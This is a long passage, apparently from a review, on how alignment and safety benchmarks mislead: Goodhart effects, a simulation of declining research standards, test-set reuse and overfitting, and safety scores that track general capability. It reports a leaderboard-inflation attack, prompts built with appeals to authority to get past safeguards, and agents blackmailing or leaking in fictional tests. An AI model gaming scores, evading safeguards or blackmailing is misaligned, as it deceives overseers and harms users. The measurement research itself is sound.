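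Some evidence suggests that the errors in one kind of alignment proxy are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which score texts so that developers can train language models on the scores. The scores for 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 passages generated by a language model had distributions mostly consistent with light tails, though one of the random samples was ambiguous. Errors in benchmark scores across methods could behave differently from these scores of texts. To measure those errors, researchers would need to know the true gains of many methods, including the rare extreme ones. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers who train a model cannot locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. A field that chooses among methods faces the same difficulty unless it has some independent measure of the target.

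### Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories

The three-part score describes competition among existing methods. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation concerns how the research practices behind such methods change over time. It has 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheat. Each time step has a research stage and a stage in which one laboratory replaces another.

In the research stage, each laboratory begins a study with probability

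*h* = 1 − 0.2 · log₁₀(effort)

This is about 0.63 at the initial effort of 75 and rises to 1 at the minimum effort of 1. The laboratory then either tests a new hypothesis or repeats a published one, depending on its replication rate. If a share *b* of new hypotheses is true, a laboratory with power *W* and false-positive rate α gets a positive result from a new hypothesis with probability

Pr(+) = *bW* + (1 − *b*)α

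Journals publish all replications, but they publish results on new hypotheses only when those results are positive. A laboratory earns 1 point for a new finding and 0.5 for a replication. If another group tries to replicate its finding, the laboratory gains 0.1 points when the result holds up and loses 100 when it doesn't.

In the replacement stage, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most accumulated points founds a successor. The successor inherits its founder's power, effort and replication rate, but each trait that the experimenters allow to evolve has a 1 percent chance of a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million time steps each, and averaged the results.

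With *W* at 0.8, *b* at 0.1 and no replications, the formulas give the following output for a single laboratory:

| Effort | Studies per 100 time steps | True findings published | False findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

A careless laboratory publishes more true findings as well as more false ones, because it runs more studies with the same power to detect real effects. Readers gain little from the extra true findings, since they cannot tell which eight of the laboratory's 68 findings are true. This pattern depends on the assumption that effort affects false positives but not power. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) generalizes the model so that the effort that reduces false positives also eliminates some true positives.

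Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power evolve. Raising power without more effort also raises the false positive rate, so both rose to 100 percent and every study gave a publishable result. They call this case unrealistic. The decline in effort described earlier comes from the more important experiment, in which they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve.

### What replication does in the model

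In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its published description. Kohrt wrote the new code without first looking at the original program. It reproduced four of the five figures of results, but not the one from the experiment in which the replication rate could evolve along with effort. A coding error in the original program had made every simulated laboratory use the initial replication rate of 1 percent, whatever rate it had inherited.

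With the error fixed, replication spreads until nearly all studies are replications, after about 730,000 time steps, and then declines. This is mostly because of how publication points are awarded. At an effort of 75, a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5 percent chance of earning 1 point, while a replication always earns 0.5 points. Laboratories that replicate therefore do better, and careless ones do best because they complete more replications. But as effort declines, studies of new hypotheses give positive results more often. Once effort is below about 3.6, they do so more than half the time and earn more points on average than replications. In their own correction, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) accept the error and maintain that their conclusions still hold.

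The finding that effort collapses even when half of all studies are replications was unaffected, because those runs used a fixed replication rate. To understand why such a severe penalty fails, Smaldino and McElreath compared laboratories with an effort of 75 and laboratories with an effort of 15 in a version without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories had the higher average payoff. But some careless ones escaped detection by chance and had the highest payoffs of all, which is the winner's curse again, applied to laboratories instead of methods. When only the top laboratories found successors, these careless laboratories' methods spread.

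In an earlier model, from McElreath and Smaldino (2015), *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, repeated studies gradually separate true hypotheses from false ones, but whatever makes the first finding unreliable also makes the replications unreliable. A similar problem affects benchmark research. If another group repeats a sycophancy experiment with fresh questions, it removes *e* from the result but not *M*, so a method that works by making models contrarian will replicate successfully.

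The evidence that real sciences follow the model is suggestive. Smaldino and McElreath examined 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. They found that the average power to detect a small effect was only 24 percent and had not improved, despite repeated calls for larger studies. This is what one would expect if journals and employers reward small, quick studies. But the simulation predicts that methods get worse, whereas in the data they stayed poor. Methods may already have become as poor as the model predicts they will get, or other habits may keep power low. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, describes how selective reporting can sustain the problem. Published effect estimates are often too large by a factor of two or more, which encourages further noisy studies based on unrealistic expectations.

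### Does the model apply to alignment research?

Smaldino and McElreath think their result is robust if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort lets a laboratory produce more, though they did not do a full sensitivity analysis. The effort condition is very plausible for alignment research, since tests outside the standard benchmark take time. Positive results can also take little effort, because a group can often run many variants of a method on a public benchmark and write up whichever one beats the baseline. The condition on negative results is harder to judge. A method that fails to improve sycophancy scores probably makes a less attractive paper, but showing that a popular method fails may attract a lot of attention.

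Alignment research is a fairly small field, which reduces some distortions and worsens others. With ten competing methods instead of 100, the winner's score overstates its true gain by less. Researchers may also know which groups do careful work, so that a good reputation makes up for a shorter list of papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that in some disciplines the esteem of peers, the importance of the topic and the quality of the work can be enough to counteract the pressure to publish. But when there are few groups, a single prominent result can determine what all of them work on, and few people are available to check it.

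The simulation fits work inside AI companies less well. A company can pay researchers for methods that work in its products, and it may learn from users that a model that did well on the benchmark still flatters them. Its researchers also don't necessarily need a long publication record to keep their jobs. But a team may gain more internal support from a rising score than from a failed test, and if the company publishes only its successes, outsiders see a selected sample. These pressures could have an effect similar to the one in the simulation, but through promotions and budgets rather than through students who start new laboratories.

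The decline is also slow, which is another reason for caution. One laboratory in 100 closes at each time step, so a laboratory lasts 100 steps on average. The wave of replication in the corrected model peaks only after about 7,300 laboratory lifetimes, far longer than any scientific field has existed. Smaldino and McElreath note that copying successful colleagues would speed up the process, and alignment researchers can copy a method within days. The simulation is therefore a reason to expect alignment research to move in a particular direction, but it provides no estimate of how far the field has moved.

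Researchers may also respond to incentives on purpose, which the simulation leaves out. In the model by You and colleagues, each researcher divides one unit of effort between work that would survive careful checking and work that only improves appearances. If *t* is the share that goes to the former, the payoff is

*f*(*t*) + (1 − *q*)γ(1 − *t*)

where *f* is the return on sound work, *q* is again the probability of verification and γ is the return on improving appearances. As verification becomes rarer, *t* falls. It reaches zero when (1 − *q*)γ is at least as large as the return on the first bit of sound work. The past reliability of a field's scores has no place in this condition, so a conference with an excellent record could still be close to collapse. The complete collapse depends on the assumption that polishing never becomes less rewarding. If the tenth round of tuning on a benchmark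 brings less than the first, researchers would go on doing some sound work.

The available figures on what employers and funders reward come from outside alignment research. The rise in publications among newly hired CNRS researchers was measured in evolutionary biologists, and Smaldino and McElreath say the wider evidence that search committees count papers is anecdotal. You et al. present a theoretical model without career data. One could test the career mechanism by comparing the later careers of alignment researchers whose methods narrowly won first place on a benchmark with those of researchers whose methods narrowly missed it. If the winners received more job offers, grants and citations even though their methods did no better on tests outside the benchmark, the field would be rewarding scores beyond the alignment gains they stand for.

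## Reusing one test set across a whole community

The five contests at the end of the three-part example each used fresh questions, so luck never added more than 2.9 points to the winner's score. But most fields keep the same test set for years. If the 500 sycophancy questions never change, a method's successors can inherit its luck on those questions as well as its real merits. In the extreme case, where every round adds as much luck as the first, the final winner scores about 43 points instead of 32, but would lose 14.5 of them on new questions.

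Adaptive overfitting is score inflation that occurs when earlier results on a test set influence what people submit next. It can be severe in theory, but researchers who have looked for it in popular machine-learning benchmarks have mostly found very little.

### What a test set guarantees

A test set works like an opinion poll. Its items are a random sample of all the items one could have asked about, and the share a model gets right is an estimate of the share it would get right overall. This works only if nobody used that particular sample to choose the model. Under that condition, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score on *n* items is off by more than ε:

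Pr(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 1,000 items, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the score is off by more than 4.3 percentage points.

If a field tests *k* models that all existed before anyone saw a score, each model is still independent of the sample, so the chance that at least one has a large error is at most the sum of the *k* individual chances. Keeping that total at 5 percent requires a margin of 6.4 points for 100 models, compared with 4.3 for one model, and only 8.0 for 10,000. The error is of order √(log *k* / *n*), which grows very slowly with the number of models.

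This reasoning fails if people look at the scores before designing their next model, because the hundredth model then contains some information about the sample and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly. One can still get a guarantee by counting every model that people might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. But the number of such sequences grows exponentially with *k*, so its logarithm grows in proportion to *k*, and the error can be as large as order √(*k* / *n*). For 100 models and 1,000 items, leaving out constants, the earlier bound is about 0.07 and this one is about 0.32. Reducing the second figure to 0.07 would require about 22,000 items.

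### The worst case and the Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that reaches the larger order of error. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items with secret answers. A competitor submits 100 lists of random answers, throws away those that score below 50 percent and combines the rest by majority vote. The remaining lists are right on about 51.3 percent of the items on average, by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list gets about 57 percent right, compared with about 54 percent for the best single list. With 1,000 random lists, the combined list gets about 71 percent right and the best single list about 55 percent. The competitor would still be guessing on any other items.

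Sincere researchers don't submit random answers, but a group does something similar when it combines the components of every method that beat the average, if some of those methods did so only by luck.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much competitors learn from the leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step, say 5 points. If a submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the competitor can't tell whether the submission just missed the threshold or scored far below it. Most of the random lists in the attack would then reveal almost nothing.

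The proof uses the same kind of bit counting that Arora and Zhang later applied to ImageNet. With a step of 5 points, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, and 285 bits are enough to describe any history of 100 submissions. A history of 100 exact scores on 1,000 items can take nearly 1,000 bits. Fewer possible histories mean fewer possible submissions to guard against, and the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3). For a test of 1,000 items, again without constants, the guarantees compare as follows:

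| Submissions | Models fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact scores shown | Adaptive, with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | No guarantee | 0.25 |

The Ladder achieves this by keeping only the best score so far accurate and giving no estimate for submissions that fail to improve on it. Blum and Hardt also tried a version that replaces the fixed step with a test of whether the improvement exceeds its statistical noise. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle did. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking when there is little overfitting to correct. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and from a simulated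 attack, in which Kaggle's usual method gave a strongly inflated score and the Ladder gave a nearly correct one.

A test set is harder to protect from a whole community than from a single competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a competitor who opens several accounts, each with its own Ladder, and finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A hundred research groups that publish all their results resemble one competitor with a hundred accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which avoids the assumption that every team has a single account.

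They also point out that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without intending to. If they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences, they get roughly as little information from it as they would from the Ladder.

### New tests for old image classifiers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for adaptive overfitting in two of the most heavily used benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Researchers had been competing on both for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a wide range of older and newer models on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures.

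Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The rest had to come from adaptive overfitting to the old images or from the new images being harder.

To test whether repeated tuning on the old images had inflated the scores, the team compared models from different years. The newest models followed the most rounds of tuning, so inflation would have made them lose the most, and each extra point on the old test would have come with less than one extra point on the new test. Instead, each extra point came with 1.69 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. An older CIFAR-10 method based on random features fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent, while the best model fell only from 98.4 to 95.5. The rankings hardly changed on either benchmark.

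Some of this pattern is a ceiling effect, because a model with 98 percent accuracy makes so few mistakes that it loses few points on a moderately harder test. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fit their data better on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. On that scale, the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model and the random-features method fell by the same amount, about 0.45. On ImageNet, the best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet, a much older model, by 0.32. The slopes above 1 are therefore slightly weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than they appear, and a small adaptive effect on ImageNet remains possible. But the data give no sign that years of competition on these images produced mostly false progress.

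Difficulty is the more likely cause of the drop. The team had asked at least ten online workers per image whether it showed the intended category, and built three versions of the new ImageNet test according to how many workers agreed. On the version whose level of agreement was closest to the original test's, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When at least 70 percent of the workers had to agree on each image, accuracy was 3.2 points lower, and with the images that workers agreed on most, it was 2.1 points higher. All three versions contained correctly labelled images from the same pool. Small choices in building a test can therefore change scores by about 14 points, which makes it very hard to measure overfitting by building a new test.

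Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that any amount of tuning might make every model lose about the same number of points. Such a loss would not change the slope or the ranking. Detecting it would require a second test set drawn at random from the same images as the first.

### Kaggle's hidden halves

Kaggle competitions have such a second set. The organisers divide the test items into a public part, used for the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, used to pick the winner. If competitors overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

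The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. The exception was a contest whose organisers had not divided the items at random. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions on a public test of only 3,171 items, far too many for the adaptive bound to guarantee anything. Its top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public one.

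Most of the large contests showed signs of small effects. Their public and private scores differed more often than chance alone would predict in a simplified model, and the top submissions differed most. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is partly because many competitors used similar models, so a chance difference affected all of them at once. In very large tests, even a tiny difference is also statistically significant.

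The competitions with clear gaps are more relevant to alignment research. Several had very small tests, including one with 90 public items, and another took all its test data from seven people. Small tests make scores noisier and make it easier to work out which items are in the public part. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between test and real-world data may be a more pressing problem than reuse. But their evidence covers contests with a fixed end date, and a research field can keep the same benchmark much longer.

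### Why the worst case is rare

One explanation is that researchers test many models that are nearly the same. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and measured how often the two models in each pair were both right or both wrong on the same picture. Pairs agreed on 85 percent of the pictures on average, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes had been independent.

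When two models make the same mistakes, an easy sample raises both scores equally and doesn't change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each get about three-quarters of 500 questions right. If their mistakes are independent, sampling alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If they are both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the questions, it falls to 1.7 points, so chance has less influence on which model scores higher.

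Similarity between models also lets a test set support more evaluations. Under the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and be 95 percent confident that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the observed similarity roughly quadruples that number. If one also assumes that all models get a common set of easy pictures right and make independent mistakes on the rest, it rises to about 100 million. Mania and colleagues note that the mistakes aren't exactly independent, since models also share mistakes on hard pictures, but think this probably makes the real limit even higher. These figures apply to models fixed in advance. If researchers choose models based on earlier test results, the test set supports fewer of them, because the calculation must also count the models they might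 have tried.

A second explanation is the number of possible answers. On a yes/no test, anyone who learns that an answer is wrong also learns the right one. With 1,000 categories, learning that an answer is wrong rules out only one of them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that in the main case they consider, the worst possible overfitting after *k* submissions to a test with *n* items and *m* categories is of order √(*k* / (*nm*)), ignoring logarithmic factors. An attacker then needs about *m* times as many submissions to inflate a score by the same amount. Their best attack on ImageNet used an existing model to narrow down the likely answers, and gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. The random-answer attack on a yes/no test gains about 7 points with the same ratio of submissions to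 items.

This second explanation is little reassurance for alignment, because many safety scores record only whether a model passed or failed, which is the two-answer case. Feldman and colleagues also advise counting only the items whose answers are still uncertain. If nearly all models answer 400 of the 500 sycophancy questions correctly, their scores differ mainly on the remaining 100, and the benchmark is effectively much smaller than it looks.

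### Tuning directly on the test set

The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle infer overfitting from what happened after many people had used a test. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced it deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two with images or similar signals and three with text. In each run, they trained one type of model with 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They then picked the combination with the best accuracy on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, and the one with the best accuracy on the test set. The difference in test accuracy between the two measures how much selecting on the test set inflates the result.

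Selecting on the test set inflated scores for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark. The average gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller benchmark in which models decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For 20 of the 24 combinations that the main text shows in detail, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets of data.

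The rankings barely changed either. On three benchmarks, the eight model types ranked in the same order whichever way the researchers chose the settings, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set may do little harm to comparisons and that researchers should report it openly.

But this result depends on every model being tuned the same way. On MRPC, the top two model types scored 86.23 and 85.96 percent after tuning on validation data. If the second alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.13 percent and taken first place. Comparing the gain with the variation between runs is also less reassuring for a field than for a single paper, because random variation averages out over many papers, whereas tuning on the test set always pushes scores up.

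The experiment also leaves out the overfitting that builds up gradually when many groups use the same test. Fregonara and colleagues note that they measured only one search at a time. They also note that an adaptive search could overfit more, since each set of 30 settings was random and no choice depended on an earlier score. AI agents that keep revising a method to raise one score would be a more demanding case.

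### What carries over to alignment metrics

Alignment researchers also share test sets. *RefusalGuard* (2026) evaluates a training method on AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench, three public collections of harmful requests. It does not train on these requests. This guards against the model overfitting to them, but it can't prevent the field from favouring methods that happen to suit them. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses four other public datasets and has an AI model decide which responses are unsafe.

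Similarity between models probably helps here too, because many alignment methods start from the same few language models, and two slightly different versions of one model are likely to fail on many of the same prompts. But an evaluation made of long conversations or agent tasks may have only a few dozen scenarios, which makes the error larger. With 50 scenarios, the error from comparing 100 methods fixed in advance is of order 0.30, about as large as the adaptive figure for 1,000 items.

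Prompts give researchers more freedom than the settings that Fregonara and colleagues varied. A learning rate affects everything a model learns, so researchers can't easily use it to fix one particular mistake, but a researcher who has read the failed conversations can write an instruction for those situations. Every rewording also counts as another evaluation, whether or not it appears in the paper. A group that tries 20 instructions for the model and five for the judge has 100 scores to choose from, even if it proposes only one method.

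*RAS* (2026) tested a narrower kind of reuse, in which the same prompts serve two steps of one calculation. It scores a model's safety by comparing the model's internal activity with a "refusal direction", a pattern that researchers derive from a set of prompts. Using the same prompts to derive the direction and to score the model could inflate the result. Across five prompt sets, reuse raised the combined score by only 0.011 on average, and some scores were higher with different prompts. This is reassuring about that one calculation, but it doesn't measure the effect of reuse across a community, because no community had spent years choosing methods by this score.

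AI judges add a problem that the image benchmarks don't have. Repeated runs average out random variation in a judge's verdicts, but they don't correct a consistent bias. If a judge consistently mistakes a polite tone for a safe answer, methods that make models more polite will score well on any set of prompts, so testing on new prompts with the same judge would not expose the error.

No published study seems to have rebuilt an alignment or safety benchmark by following its original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. The closest is *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests based on government and company policies. AI agents rewrote all the old prompts and added new categories of risk. The researchers then tested 14 models on English prompts from both versions. The same AI judge scored both, from 0 if a model always complied to 1 if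 it always refused.

Scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new version, but the changes varied widely between models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, moving from fourth place to ninth, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.8, so the order changed far more than it did on ImageNet. Sampling noise alone can't explain drops of 0.2, since the new English test had 670 prompts and a typical random error of at most about 0.02.

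These drops could mean that developers had adapted some models to the 2024 prompts or to similar ones. But the agents deliberately made the new prompts more realistic and began half of them with an appeal to authority meant to get around a model's safeguards. A model vulnerable to such appeals would do worse even if nobody had tuned it on the old benchmark. To separate these explanations, researchers would need new prompts written the same way as the 2024 ones, without the added appeals to authority, and models or methods that developers had tuned on the old prompts to different degrees.

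Even a perfectly rebuilt test set would show only whether scores hold up on new items of the same kind, which is what the ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle studies examined. It would not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on the old and new versions of AIR-BENCH. According to *AIR-BENCH Live*, their scores on the new version were entirely due to the providers' moderation filters, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The perfect scores held up on new prompts without showing how either model would have answered them.

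## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

A safety score can hold up on new questions simply because it reflects general ability, which helps on almost any test. If a benchmark rewards knowledge and reasoning, a company that trains a larger model for commercial reasons will also get a better safety score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that a research community can mistake such gains for safety progress, because many of its benchmarks measure both capability and safety. They call it safetywashing when people present capability improvements as safety advances, whether or not they mean to mislead.

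Capability usually contributes to the metric-specific part of the three-part score. It contributes to the true gain only if the safety property itself depends on capability.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. With *B*ᵢⱼ for the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ for the weight of that benchmark, each model's capability score is

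capabilityᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ

The squares of the 12 weights add up to 1, so if the weights were equal, the capability score would be the model's average result multiplied by √12. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the table. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet had chat training, the capability score accounted for 78 percent.

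Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark, set up so that higher always means safer. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and scores on the mathematics tests of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

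These are some of their 2024 results for chat models:

| Benchmark or metric | What a high safety score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Good answers about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
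| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| IFEval | Obedience to checkable instructions | 0.58 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Answers that don't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
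| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for building weapons | −0.89 |

(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, rather than with the capability score.) Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Training compute gave similar results, including a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA.

The sycophancy result raises the opposite problem from safetywashing. More capable models agreed with users more often, so a method that reduced sycophancy could look useless if researchers compared a new model that used it with an older, weaker one that didn't.

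Calibration shows how a small difference between metrics can let capability in. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. For a model that is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*, it equals

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

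Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always reports 100 percent confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.10. In the comparison across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, which omits the second term, had the correlation of 0.20 shown in the table.

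### How scaling earns credit for a method

A single developer can misread a score by comparing a new model with a smaller old one. The field-level effect begins when reviewers, funders and other groups act on such comparisons. Ordinary competition to build better models raises the scores even if nobody trains on the benchmark.

Suppose an honesty benchmark gives a model 50 points plus 4 for each unit of capability. Method A has no effect on honesty, but well-funded groups use it on large models. Method B adds 3 points, and a small group tests it on small models.

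| Capability | No method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | – | 57 |
| 2 | 58 | – | 61 |
| 3 | 62 | 62 | – |
| 4 | – | 66 | – |
| 5 | – | 70 | – |
| Average | 58 | 66 | 59 |

On average, method A gains 8 points and method B gains 1. But at a capability of 3, models with and without method A both score 62, while method B adds 3 points at both capability levels tested. A field that copies the method with the largest average gain will therefore choose A over B, even though only B raised scores among equally capable models.

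Researchers could avoid this mistake by always comparing the same model before and after applying a method. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last once a benchmark is popular, though they note that holding the model constant is common in some areas, such as detecting unusual inputs. In research on image corruption, early safety metrics controlled for capability, but later work used metrics that didn't. Google DeepMind reported results from the "disambiguated" half of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure for its Gemma models. BBQ included this half only as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

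The paper also describes social reasons why capability work gets labelled as safety work. People tend to assume that research from a safety team is about safety, companies want to appear responsible, and grant applicants may present their projects in terms that appeal to safety funders. These selection pressures are plausible, but the study measured correlations between scores, not how often any of this happens.

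### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested the relationship on other models, although neither repeated the original calculation exactly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analysed 48 of those benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety. The pattern held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

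This supports the 2024 finding but doesn't mean that larger models always look safer. In the scores used for the question-by-question analysis, privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative relationship with capability. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions to the overall pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measured how cautious a model was rather than how capable.

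Desai and colleagues also looked at why a bias test might measure reasoning. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and the average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

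The evidence is less uniform for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ren and colleagues had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark, because researchers use it to study the supervision of stronger models, and found that GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.

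One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent actions are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe ones. The safe-only correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, before the set grew to 20. In separate tests, more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 on 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 on an expanded set of 40, but the data are too noisy to show whether the relationship really changed.

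*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents can be more vulnerable to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. So far, safetywashing seems to be a greater risk for tests of knowledge and judgement than for tests of how agents act.

Wang and colleagues also ran roughly the same analysis as in the honesty example, using real data instead of invented numbers. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability could predict, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, although the 95 percent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that their results agree for one kind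 of safety. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score, perhaps partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

### Objections to using the correlation

Some safety properties may require capability. A model can't correct a user's mistake unless it can detect it. If a method improves honesty by teaching a model to check facts, the model's capability score may rise too, and adjusting for capability would then understate the method's benefit.

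Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark highly correlated with general capability may measure a desirable property, but argue that the property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. This is a good reason to direct research funding elsewhere if scaling continues and the improvement comes before the harm. The argument matters much less to a hospital choosing a model today, which needs an honest model regardless of whether the honesty came from scale or from safety research.

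A model can also become more dangerous as it improves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might be judged less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons. WMDP reflects this kind of danger, and Ren and colleagues consider it unlikely to be used for safetywashing because scaling lowers its score. Yet its correlation with general capability, −0.89, is as strong as any in the table. A weak model gets a good WMDP score by knowing little, so researchers can't use the score to tell a safety method from poor training unless they also check what else the model has lost.

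A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. Random scores would also be unrelated to capability. Even a benchmark that measures only capability would have a correlation of just 0.40 if its noise had 5.25 times the variance of the capability part, since 1/√(1 + 5.25) = 0.40. MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, had a correlation of 0.47, just above the cutoff for "low", but most models already scored close to 100 percent on it, so there was little difference between them to measure.

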